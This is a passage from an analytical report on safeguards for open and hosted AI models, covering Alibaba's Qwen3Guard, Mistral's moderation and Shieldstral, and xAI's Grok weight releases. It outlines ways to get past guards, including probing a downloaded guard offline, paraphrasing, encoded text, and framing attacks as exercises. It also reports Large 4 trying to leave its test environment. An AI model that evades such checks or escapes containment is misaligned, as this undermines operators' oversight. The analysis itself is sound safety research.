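3. Both guards labelled the second half. Where they disagreed, the sample became "controversial".
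4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

Zhao and colleagues write that training on extra safe samples makes a guard more permissive, but later call the guard trained that way the strict one. The first version is what one would expect, so they may have swapped the names. The procedure works either way, because it only needs one strict guard and one permissive one. In a last cleaning step, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, helped correct labelling errors, which raised average scores by about half a point to one point out of 100.

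A company that installs the guard can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), and can switch between them without retraining it. On Aegis, a test set with strict labels, the largest guard scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set, whose labels are more permissive, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

### Scores against rival guard models

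Qwen3Guard comes in two variants, each available with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Gen reads a whole prompt or answer and writes a verdict, a category and, for answers, whether the model refused. Stream checks an answer while the main model is still producing it. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100 for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

| Test sets | Gen | Stream | Best rival average |
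|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 88.3 | 87.0 (PolyGuard-Qwen-7B) |
| English answers | 83.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 (WildGuard-7B) |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 84.4 | 68.4 (PolyGuard-Qwen-7B) |
| Chinese answers | 87.1 | 85.0 | 63.0 (NemoGuard-8B) |
| Prompts in many languages | 85.0 | 82.7 | 80.9 (PolyGuard-Qwen-7B) |
| Answers in many languages | 77.6 | 75.8 | 74.0 (PolyGuard-Qwen-7B) |

These averages favor Qwen3Guard because they use whichever of its modes scored higher on each test set, while its rivals have only one mode. With a single mode across all seven sets of English prompts, Gen averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. A company that knows which policy it wants does benefit from having both modes, but it can't pick the better one after seeing the results.

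The lead on English answers is sturdier. In strict mode throughout, Gen averages 83.6, still well ahead of WildGuard.

Much of Gen's lead over PolyGuard on Chinese prompts comes from one in-house test set on politically sensitive topics, where Gen scores 88.6 and PolyGuard 48.3. Without that set, the gap shrinks from about 17 points to 5. Other developers had no reason to train for Alibaba's view of what is politically harmful, so the set mostly measures whether a guard follows Alibaba's policy.

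The smallest guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, does surprisingly well, scoring 88.1 on English prompts and 82.0 on English answers. That helps people who run models at home, because a guard this small adds little to the memory they need.

### Checking each token as it appears

The team trains Gen by supervised fine-tuning, showing it the policy and a conversation and adjusting its weights until it is likely to write the correct verdict. Using Gen to check a long answer while it is being written is slow, because each check rereads the text from the start. If Gen checks after every 32 tokens, an answer of 960 tokens needs 30 checks, which cover 14,880 tokens. Stream processes the 960 tokens once.

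Stream can do this because the team attached small classifiers, called heads, to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. At each token, the heads turn the model's internal state into probabilities for the three verdicts and for the categories of harm. One set handles the prompt and another the answer.

Training the heads requires a label for every token, and people disagree about the exact word at which an answer turns harmful, so the team automated the labelling. It cut each harmful answer off after each token and had several models continue the text. If Gen flagged at least 85% of the continuations, that token became a candidate for the start of the harm. But some models would have written something harmful from almost any beginning, so a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, also judged only the text so far. The first token that failed both tests marked the start of the harm, and every later token got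 the same label.

The training objective is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a head gives to the correct label. A head that gives it 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.3. The loss for a prompt, $\mathcal{L}_q$, and for an answer of $T$ tokens, $\mathcal{L}_r$, are:

$$\mathcal{L}_q = \mathcal{L}_{q\text{-risk}} + \mathcal{L}_{q\text{-cat}}$$

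$$\mathcal{L}_r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathcal{L}_{r\text{-risk}}^{(t)} + \mathcal{L}_{r\text{-cat}}^{(t)}\right)$$

Here "risk" refers to the verdict and "cat" to the category of harm. The category terms count only when the correct verdict is unsafe or controversial.

Stream flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look bad, so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless reply. Its scores are usually two or three points below Gen's because it has to judge the text before it is complete.

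To measure the delay, human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers. Stream's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. It did worse on 569 samples that included the model's reasoning, flagging the harm within 128 tokens in about 67%. In the remaining third, Stream flagged the harm later or not at all, so a reader could see a paragraph or more of harmful text.

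### One request, on a server and at home

Suppose someone asks a model for a short story in which a character forges a prescription, with enough detail for a reader to copy the forgery. Qwen describes how a server with Stream would handle such a request.

The server sends the prompt to the main model and to Stream at the same time. Stream might label the prompt controversial, because crime stories are common and most are harmless. In strict mode the server would stop there, but in loose mode it lets the main model begin. The opening sentences introduce a pharmacist and a nervous customer, and Stream marks each token safe. When the text turns to the layout of a real prescription form, Stream flags two tokens in a row and the server cuts the answer off. The reader may have seen the first few words of the instructions, unless the server buffers a little text before displaying it.

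When a user sends the same request to the same weights at home, nothing else checks it. If the story gets past the model's refusal training, the model finishes it, including the forgery instructions. The user could have installed Stream, but someone who wants those instructions has no reason to.

A company that runs a downloaded model for its customers wants to avoid harmful answers and can set up the guard the same way Alibaba does. A free guard therefore mostly helps honest operators of open models and does very little to stop people who download a model to misuse it.

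### Using the guard to train a model

Qwen3Guard can also protect downloaded copies of a model if the developer uses it while training that model. Zhao and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can answer directly or reason first, and named the result Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.

They used reinforcement learning with prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, many of them disguised. Qwen3-4B answered each prompt eight times. The team dropped prompts where all eight answers were safe or all eight were unsafe, because the model can't learn much from answers that all get the same rating. This left about 20,000 training samples.

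The first reward was simple. An answer earned 1 if the guard judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The second reward also used a score for helpfulness, $h$, from a separate model:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, a harmful answer with a helpfulness score of 4 gets a reward of −10, a refusal with a score of 1 gets −5, and a safe partial answer with a score of 2 gets 2. The model therefore does better by refusing than by causing harm, but does best by giving a safe, useful answer.

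The next table shows the results on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, followed by four general tests. All figures are percentages.

| Mode and version | Safe (Qwen3-235B as judge) | Safe (WildGuard as judge) | Refused | Arena-Hard (preference) | AIME25 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
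| Direct, safety reward only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct, combined reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning, before | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Reasoning, safety reward only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Reasoning, combined reward | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The model learned to refuse nearly everything when trained with the safety reward alone. The combined reward made it much safer, and in direct mode it refused less often than before. In one example, a user asks how to stage a fatal fall, supposedly for a thriller. The original model describes a rigged staircase, while the retrained one gives advice on the characters' motives and on misdirection.

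The two judges differ on how safe the model became. With reasoning switched on, WildGuard still rated 2.6% of its answers unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated 16.6% unsafe. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the model might do worse against other kinds of tricks. The team's conclusion that the model keeps its general capability seems a little generous, since its GPQA score fell from 55.9 to 51.2.

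Still, the method worked well on Qwen3-4B, an open model. Before the training, the stricter judge rated more than half of the model's answers to these prompts unsafe. Featherless' *Qwen3-4B-SafeRL* (2025) dates the retrained model to 30 September 2025 and gives its licence as Apache 2.0.

The team also ran Stream alongside an unchanged Qwen3-4B. When Stream flagged something, the system went back a short way in the output and had the model try again, up to five times. By the stricter judge, the share of safe responses rose to 85.7% in direct mode, almost the same as after retraining, but only to 72.0% with reasoning, compared with 83.4% after retraining. So for this model, retraining worked at least as well as the filter. Of the two protections, only retraining is built into the model people download, although a user with the weights can train it away.

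That would make the method an obvious candidate for Alibaba's larger open models. A search found no document that describes any main Qwen model, open or Max, as trained with a reward from Qwen3Guard. Zhao and colleagues report it only for the 4-billion-parameter model, and the launch accounts of Qwen4-Max mention safety datasets but not Qwen3Guard. Alibaba may have used the method without writing about it. It may also have decided against it because of the loss on GPQA, since companies compete on such scores.

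### What Alibaba's cloud customers pay for

The guard's weights are free under Apache 2.0, but a company still has to run them. *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B*, a guide from the widely used model-serving program vLLM, shows how to run the largest Gen model on a single graphics processor. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail toolkit also includes both variants, as documented in *Qwen3Guard* and *Qwen3Guard-Stream*. A firm with engineers can set this up easily, but the guard checks only text, not images.

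Alibaba's cloud business sells a service called AI Guardrails, which Qwen says is powered by Qwen3Guard technology. To use it with Qwen models on Model Studio, Alibaba's platform for hosted models, customers activate and authorise the service, then add a short instruction to each request, according to Alibaba Cloud. If the service finds something harmful, the customer receives an error message instead of an answer.

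So this protection is optional even on Alibaba's own servers. Some other filtering probably runs, because Alibaba mentions moderation systems that block unsafe prompts and outputs, including those involving minors. It is unclear how much of that filtering applies to a customer who hasn't bought AI Guardrails.

The service comes in two grades, and the model series determines which one a customer gets.

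| | Pro | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Model series | Qwen-Max and Qwen-VL-Max | All others |
| Recommended version | Based on Qwen3Guard | Based on Qwen3Guard |
| Extra check by a larger language model | In some cases | Not mentioned |
| Price per 1,000 tokens | CNY 0.003 | CNY 0.0004 |

At the prices in Alibaba Cloud's *Activation and billing*, a customer would pay 6,000 yuan for Pro or 800 yuan for Standard for a million conversations, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer.

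Alibaba seems to divide its models by capability and price rather than by whether they are open or closed, because "all others" also covers closed models such as Qwen3.6-Plus. In its matched pair, though, a customer of the hosted Qwen3.8-Max can switch on Pro, while someone who downloads Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B starts with no filter.

A company that downloads a model can narrow the gap by paying Alibaba to check the model's prompts and answers. Alibaba sells these checks separately from its models, at 15 yuan per 10,000 calls for text and 30 yuan for images. The company would have to share its users' conversations with Alibaba, which some companies use open models to avoid. It could instead adapt the free guard itself, and Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for safety guardrail risk detection* shows how, using the smallest version.

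Some of the paid filtering is for purposes other than preventing harm. Alongside pornography, weapons and drugs, the hosted service has labels for political figures, political entities and five religions. Customers can turn off most labels, but not the "red-line" ones. The service checks for these kinds of content by default, but customers have to switch on the check for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to get around a model's limits) and, since January 2026, pay extra for it.

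Publishing the guard may also make the hosted models easier to attack. Attackers can download Qwen3Guard, try thousands of phrasings against it in private, and send only those it misses to Alibaba's servers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing and disguised wording may get past it. The hosted version could differ enough to stop such attacks, and the extra check in Pro should help, but nobody outside Alibaba can easily check this.

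### Two teams, and newer checks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, credits Alibaba with a "two-layered safety strategy" in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Qwen team, which works on the models, is responsible for one layer, and Alibaba's security team is responsible for the other. The index does not detail each team's responsibilities. Its description relies on public material because Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey.

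The Qwen team seems to handle training, while the security team handles filters, monitoring and incidents on Alibaba's services. If so, open models benefit mainly from the Qwen team's work. Qwen3Guard only partly fits this split, because the Qwen team built and published it and the cloud business then turned it into a product. That made it useful for both open and closed models, which a filter built only for Alibaba's servers would not have been.

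Alibaba has since added more powerful checks to the paid service, in which a "detection agent" looks for risks that customers define themselves. Alibaba Cloud's *Pricing for detection Agent* lists a text version that runs on Qwen3.6-Plus, at 250 yuan per 10,000 slices of text, and image versions that run on Qwen3-VL models. Qwen3.6-Plus is closed, so people who host their own models can't download the text version as they can Qwen3Guard. They can give a large open model the same task, but they would have to write and test the instructions and pay for the computing themselves.

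## Mistral's downloadable models and its hosted moderation

Mistral's models help separate the effect of closing a model from the effect of its strength, which is hard to do with Alibaba's. In December 2025, Mistral's largest model, Large 3, was open, while the smaller Medium 3.1 was closed.

Mistral published no safety test results with Large 3, and Stanford CRFM's researchers found none for the closed Medium 3. Much of the safety work Mistral has made public since then concerns open models. It released a free guard model in August 2026, then published outside testing and a refusal rate for Large 4 in October. Mistral's downloadable models still don't include the moderation that runs on its own servers.

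### From Mistral 7B to Large 3

In 2023 Mistral warned on the model card for Mistral 7B Instruct, its first chat model, that the model had no moderation mechanism. The warning was blunt but useful, because companies could learn from it that they had to add their own checks.

The card for Large 3 has no such warning. Mistral lists three limitations: the model isn't built mainly for step-by-step reasoning, it can perform worse than models designed for images, and it is hard to deploy. The rest of the card covers hardware, settings, uses and sample code, with nothing on safety training, safety tests or moderation. The only restriction is against using the model in a way that "infringes, misappropriates, or otherwise violates any third party's rights", which mostly concerns copyright holders.

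In the card, Mistral recommends using the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each conversation, to define "a clear environment and use case". The sample code loads a ready-made prompt from the download. A company could add safety rules to the prompt, but whoever runs the model can delete them.

Mistral also released the base version of Large 3, which was pretrained but not given the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Base models usually have little or no refusal training, so someone who wants Large 3 without refusals may not need to train them away. However, a base model is harder to use because it tends to continue a text instead of answering a question.

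Mistral AI didn't mention safety testing in the launch post either, but it pointed customers to technical documentation on an "AI Governance Hub", which may include some of what the card leaves out. But people can download the weights under Apache 2.0 without becoming customers, and they may never visit the hub.

Companies that redistribute the model also leave safety testing to developers. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* (2025) tells developers to run their own tests for their particular use. The advice is sensible for any model, but these developers have no published safety results to start from.

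### Large 3 and the closed Medium models

The best public account of Mistral's closed models covers Medium 3, the predecessor of Medium 3.1, so the table groups the two models. "None found" and "not mentioned" refer only to what Mistral published.

| Item | Medium 3 and 3.1 (closed) | Large 3 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | None found for Medium 3 | Not mentioned |
| Safety test results | None found for Medium 3 | Not mentioned |
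| Outside testers before release | None found for Medium 3 | Not mentioned |
| Risk level that would stop a release | None found for Medium 3 | Not mentioned |
| General performance results | Published | Published |
| Protection of the weights against theft | Described for Medium 3 | Not applicable |
| Version without assistant training | Not released | Released |
| Mistral's hosted moderation | Available | Available only on Mistral's servers |

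The entries for Medium 3 come from Stanford CRFM, and those for Large 3 come from its model card and launch post. The first four rows are the same for both models, so the documents don't show that Mistral did more safety work on its closed model, or that it did equal work on both.

Large 3 also seems to have been the more capable model. Its base version beat Medium 3's on all five tests in a table that NVIDIA reproduces, including competition mathematics (52 to 32.8), short factual questions (23.8 to 15.1) and programming (34.4 to 29.3). Medium 3.1 may have narrowed the gap, because these scores are for its predecessor and for models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

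Mistral reported no safety work for either Large 3, the more capable of the two models, or Medium, the closed one. Comparing them could have shown whether Mistral does more safety work for more capable models or for closed ones, but there is no difference in the published work to explain.

Mistral has promised to stress-test its models for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material and to feed the findings back into training. It has also promised to reassess the models it currently hosts and update them where needed. Stanford CRFM quotes both promises and notes that Mistral describes no particular measures. The testing during development should benefit both hosted and downloaded models, but Mistral can update only the copies on its own servers.

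Medium 3.1 remains the newest closed general-purpose model that Mistral has offered widely. Mistral replaced it in its chatbot, Le Chat, with the open-weight Medium 3.5, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one*.

### How the hosted moderation works

Mistral launched its moderation service on 7 November 2024, and Silicon Republic's *Mistral AI launches new API for content moderation* (2024) reports that the same service already protected Le Chat. It used a version of the small model Ministral 8B that Mistral had trained to sort text into nine categories. Mistral explained that the classifier judges the last message of a conversation in light of the earlier ones because what counts as undesirable depends on context. For example, "How long does it take?" is harmless after a question about baking but not after one about poisoning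 somebody.

The current classifier, mistral-moderation-2603, dates from March 2026. It separates dangerous content from criminal content, which Mistral had previously combined, and adds a category for jailbreaks. That makes eleven:

- sexual content, hate and discrimination, violence and threats
- dangerous content, criminal content, self-harm
- medical, financial and legal advice, each as its own category
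- personal data and jailbreaks

Like Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Mistral's hosted moderation has no category for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. It could flag a request for help with either only as dangerous or criminal. The three advice categories can cover legal content that a customer might still want to block, such as investment tips from a bank's chatbot.

Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes two ways to use the classifier. With the first, called custom guardrails, the customer adds rules to each request or attaches them to an agent (a model set up to carry out tasks with tools). The classifier scores the incoming message from 0 to 1 in each category, and the server blocks the request if any score is above the customer's threshold. For example, if the customer sets the threshold at 0.1 for both sexual content and self-harm, the server blocks a message that scores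 0.3 for the first and 0.05 for the second before it reaches the model. The customer can also choose to block requests when the classifier fails.

Mistral recommends this option, but it checks only the input. If a disguised request gets past the classifier and the model writes something harmful, the guardrail won't catch the answer. To check answers, the customer has to use the second option, which is to send text to the moderation API separately and write code that acts on the scores.

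In an older test, *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, the industry consortium MLCommons gave the model a "Very Good" safety rating on a French-language benchmark. MLCommons rated the model together with a filter on its answers, so the rating doesn't apply to the weights alone or to a customer who only checks prompts.

#### Published accuracy

Mistral published accuracy scores for its first classifier in 2024, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate each score, a tester moves the classifier's threshold from strict to lenient, records precision and recall at each step, plots one against the other and measures the area under the curve. A perfect classifier scores 1.

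The area under the curve is a reasonable way to compare classifiers, but it doesn't show how much harmful text gets through at the single threshold a customer has to pick. Mistral also used an internal test set, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Its current guide has no accuracy figures for the 2026 classifier, only a note that Mistral chose the default thresholds for the best performance on its own test set.

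#### The optional safety prompt

Mistral's API has also had a setting called `safe_prompt`, which adds a standard safety instruction to the start of the conversation. This requires almost no extra resources, but it works only as well as the model follows instructions.

Mistral admits in a January 2024 entry of its *Changelog* (2026) that its documentation had wrongly called the setting `safe_mode`. It also announces that the API will now reject unrecognised settings, which the API had previously ignored without any message. So a developer who copied the wrong name from the documentation had probably been running without the safety prompt and had no way of noticing. The current moderation guide doesn't mention the setting.

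#### What a downloader gets

| Measure | On Mistral's servers | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training in the assistant version | Yes | Yes, until someone trains it away |
| Safety prompt | A setting in the API | The user can write one |
| Custom guardrails | Optional | No |
| Moderation API | Optional | Only by sending text to Mistral |
| Mistral's own monitoring | Yes | No |
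| Shieldstral, Mistral's free guard model | Only if the customer runs it | Only if the user runs it |

Much of the protection is optional even for hosted customers, as it is at Alibaba, but Mistral does some checking of its own. Its terms of service, which Stanford CRFM quotes, let it use data flagged by its automated moderation to improve its products and enforce its usage policy. Data from misuse on its servers can therefore help Mistral train its next model, but the company gets no data when someone misuses a downloaded copy.

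Hosted users also get security fixes that don't involve the weights. In August 2025, Mistral changed how its API streams answers after Microsoft researchers reported that an eavesdropper could use the length of each piece of text to guess what an encrypted conversation was about. A company that streams answers from its own copy of a model has to make a similar change itself.

### Shieldstral, a guard model for download

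Mistral released its own guard model, Shieldstral, on 4 August 2026, almost a year after Alibaba released Qwen3Guard. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, runs on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, and is free under the Apache 2.0 licence. Until then, a company that downloaded Mistral Large 3 had to find a guard model elsewhere, and could have used Qwen3Guard.

Shieldstral has no fixed categories. As Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains, the user writes a policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and adds the text or image to be judged. The user can also state how strict the guard should be. The model then gives a raw score $z$ to each of the words "yes" and "no", and a short formula turns the two into a safety score:

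$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 20%, with the rest spread over other words, $s$ is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. In its tests Mistral counts anything above 0.5 as a violation, but a user can choose another threshold.

A guard model like this has to apply the policy, not just flag alarming words. To train this, Mistral wrote sets of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each version broke one policy but not a similar one. For instance, one version of a story might contain a threat, and another might contain instructions for hurting someone. Mistral also converted many public safety datasets, which label harm in different ways, into the same question format. It then merged three sets of weights: one trained on the public data, one trained on both that data and the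 generated pairs, and those of the original assistant model.

Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* gives F1 scores for each test set. The averages below are calculated from them.

| Test sets | Shieldstral (3 billion parameters) | Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sets of prompts | 87.8 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| Six sets of answers | 86.0 | 85.9 | 84.5 |

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a small adaptive model can match or outperform much larger ones with fixed categories. The claim that it can match them is well supported, but its lead over Qwen3Guard on prompts is less solid because Mistral averaged Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes. On OpenAI's moderation set, that average was 74.7 against Shieldstral's 81.4, but the loose mode alone scored 81.3 in Alibaba's own tests.

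Shieldstral's clearest advantage is that it checks images, which Qwen3Guard can't do. Large 3 and Large 4 both accept images, so a text-only guard would leave some of their input unchecked. Shieldstral beats its best rival by about 9 points on two of three image tests, and on the third it loses by about 9 to a model built around that test. It also scores only 70.3 on one multilingual set of toxic prompts, compared with 86.1 for the best rival. Mistral warns that encoded text and very long documents can make it less reliable, and attackers often use both.

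Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* describes Shieldstral as "self-hosted only", so Mistral doesn't offer it on its own servers. The free guard comes with public test scores and a technical report, while the guide to the hosted classifier has no scores. On this measure, Mistral has documented safety better for people who run their own models than for its paying customers.

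### What came with Large 4

Large 4 is the first of Mistral's large models for which press coverage describes safety work in any detail. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* reports that cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state bodies tested the model under realistic conditions between the hosted preview and the planned release of the weights. They used a version with less moderation and greater hacking ability than the public preview.

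That is the right kind of version to test before an open release, and Alibaba doesn't mention a comparable step in its accounts of Qwen4-Max. However, it is unclear whether Mistral removed refusals from the weights, which is needed to show what a modified download could do, or only switched off filters on the server.

The timing weakens the test somewhat. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes Mistral saying that the reinforcement learning behind the preview was "still in flight". The final weights received three more weeks of this training, which improved coding, defensive cybersecurity and reasoning, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Unless Mistral gave the testers updated copies, they examined a weaker model than the one it released.

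Mistral published an average refusal rate of 96.6% for Large 4 across three public tests, which it calls the best result for any open model. The tests cover more than the cyberattack requests that news.at mentioned. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT include many kinds of harm, and AgentHarm tests whether a model will use tools to carry out harmful tasks.

An average of three tests can hide a weak result. Refusal rates of 99%, 99% and 91.8% would also average 96.6%, but the model would go along with about one harmful task in twelve on the third test. The weak result might well be on AgentHarm, since developers have had less practice at training agents to refuse. To settle this, Mistral would have to report the three results separately and state whether any filter was running. Still, outsiders can download the model and the tests and check the figure, which they couldn't do with a filtered service.

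Mistral warned with the release that the protections on its API don't carry over to self-hosted copies, and that people hosting them need to add their own protections. This expands on the warning on the 2023 card.

### The case for leaving safeguards to deployers

Mistral mainly argues that harm depends on the setting. It gives the example of text that may be fine in a tool for security researchers but harmful on a mental-health platform. On this view, a general model is a neutral tool, and the company that builds a product with it should choose the safeguards because that company knows the audience.

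Mistral adds that a provider's refusals can also cause harm. Defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, and filters on closed models may block that step. Large 4 solved 93% of the 40 exercises in Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions. According to ITPro, Mistral claims that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. A hospital could also lose access to a hosted model while under attack.

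The example about settings applies to a lot of content, but some requests are dangerous in almost any setting, such as a request for a workable nerve agent recipe. Mistral seems to accept this. It trained Large 4 to refuse most harmful requests, and its promise on child sexual abuse material has no exception for unusual products. So Mistral doesn't treat its models as entirely neutral tools, and the disagreement is over how many refusals should be trained into the weights.

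Large 4 refuses openly malicious requests but solves hacking exercises in Cybench, so an attacker might get help by presenting a real target as an exercise. The model can't easily check who owns the target computer, but a provider that knows its customers can at least look at the account.

A small firm might build a homework helper on Large 3, follow the sample code and add no guard. If a pupil then asks about methods of self-harm, only the model's refusal training can prevent a harmful answer, and Mistral has published no figure for how often that training fails. The firm is responsible for choosing suitable safeguards but lacks the information to choose them well. This seems to be the biggest weakness in Mistral's position, because developers who want deployers to manage the risk have to publish what the risk is.

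Other deployers leave out safeguards because they want the harmful answers, and better documentation wouldn't change that.

Mistral has a partial answer to both cases. For the careless firm, it now offers Shieldstral, which needs only one more small processor. That is hardly an obstacle for a firm running Large 3, which needs a server with eight high-end graphics processors. Mistral could also include Shieldstral in the sample commands on its model cards, since many firms will run whatever commands they find there.

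Mistral responds to concerns about malicious users by arguing that attackers already jailbreak closed models, so refusals mainly hold back defenders. This argument has some merit for skilled attackers. But jailbreaking a hosted model is still harder than using a modified copy of Large 4, which Mistral can't change with an update or block with an account ban. The argument is also about hacking, where defenders need the same skills as attackers. It is much weaker for biological weapons, where few people have a defensive reason to ask for production steps.

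### No public safety framework found

Stanford CRFM's December 2025 report found no risk threshold for Medium 3, meaning no stated level of danger at which Mistral would delay or cancel a release. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging the company to publish a full safety framework, and a search found none published since. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that Mistral has signed the EU code, so the company may have given regulators documents that the public hasn't seen.

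Mistral has not described a safety team. Stanford CRFM found no organisation chart and no breakdown of computing power by team. The Shieldstral report lists eleven core contributors, including co-founder Guillaume Lample and Pierre Stock, the vice president of science. Senior staff evidently spent some time on the guard model, but the list doesn't show how many of the eleven work on safety permanently.

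An incident during the testing of Large 4 shows the kind of situation a framework would cover. Stock told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment and that Mistral had expected and prevented this, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions*. Mistral released the model's weights to everyone about three weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic, which saw similar behaviour in their most advanced models, have restricted access to their most cyber-capable systems.

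That may have been a sound decision, since the attempt could have been trivial. But Mistral hasn't published a rule for what kind of attempt would have stopped the release. It had also announced the timing before the outside tests finished, much as Alibaba did with Qwen3.8-Max. Mistral did give those tests as the reason for the wait, and could still have postponed the release if they had gone badly.

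## xAI's current Grok and the released weights of older versions

xAI sells access to its current Grok and releases a model's weights only after a newer one has replaced it. It waits much longer than Mistral, which released the weights of Large 4 about three weeks after it began serving the model. By the time xAI releases a model's weights, it has seen months of real use and could tell downloaders what kinds of misuse to expect, but it published no such account with Grok 2.

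### How long xAI waits

The date when training began limits how long xAI could have served each model before releasing its weights. Training of Grok-1 began around August 2023, according to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and the weights came out in March 2024, so xAI served the model for less than seven months before then. Training of Grok 2 began around February 2024, and xAI released the weights in August 2025. Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* quotes Musk calling Grok 2 the company's "best model last year". If it was in use by the end of 2024, xAI served it for between eight and eighteen months before releasing the weights.

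xAI released Grok-1 as a raw base model, according to TechEBlog's *xAI Grok 2.5 Open-Source Model Hugging Face*. Downloaders therefore didn't get the chatbot people had been using, and the model probably had little or no refusal training. Grok 2 is a finished assistant with whatever refusal training xAI gave it.

When xAI released Grok 2's weights, Musk said that Grok 3 would be open "in about 6 months", according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate*. When that period ended in February 2026, Musk had only confirmed the plan, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Sixteen months after the original promise, searches still found no report of a release.

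In these reports, Musk attached no safety condition to the promise, so the delay isn't evidence that xAI found a problem with the model. SpaceX bought xAI in the month the promise was due, and the new owner may have had other priorities.

### What came with the Grok 2 weights

The download page for Grok 2 gives short instructions for downloading 42 files, starting a server and sending a test question. Only two things on it relate to safety.

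One is a note that the model is "post-trained", with a request to use the correct chat template, the text format that marks where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. xAI doesn't mention safety in this advice, but following it could help a little, because a model may refuse less reliably when a conversation doesn't look like the ones in its training.

The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence allows free research and non-commercial use, requires commercial users to follow xAI's guidelines, and bars everyone from using Grok 2 to develop other large AI models. The guidelines might rule out some harmful uses. The ban on developing other models appears commercially motivated, and an engineer quoted by Outlook Business called some of the terms anti-competitive.

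The European Open Source AI Index likewise found "only usage information" on the page, and no paper or datasheet elsewhere. xAI last updated its safety card for Grok 4, the model it was then selling, in the same month as the Grok 2 release. The table compares the two.

| Topic | Grok 2 download page | Grok 4 model card |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Nothing | Tested with thousands of requests in six languages |
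| Jailbreaks | Nothing | Tested |
| Biology, chemistry and hacking ability | Nothing | Tested with safeguards removed |
| Honesty and political bias | Nothing | Tested |
| Safety training | "Post-trained", without detail | Mentioned, along with filtering of the training data |
| Standing instructions | None in the sample request | A refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks |
| Filters | Nothing | Biological and chemical weapons, self-harm, child sexual abuse material |
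| Licence | Community licence | Not covered |

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) also admits that "previous generations of Grok" were willing to facilitate serious crimes and easy to hijack with planted instructions. It doesn't name the generations, and xAI may have meant only Grok 3. But Grok 2 was also an earlier generation, and people who downloaded it that month would have found no such warning on its page.

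Part of the contrast comes from Grok 2's age rather than the way xAI released the two models. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that xAI had launched Grok 4 and its predecessors without publicly disclosing safety tests, so Grok 2 apparently had no public safety report even while xAI was selling it. But xAI had a set of tests ready by August 2025 and could have run them on Grok 2 before releasing its weights.

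### The safety record of the served models

#### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered whether xAI had run the tests properly.

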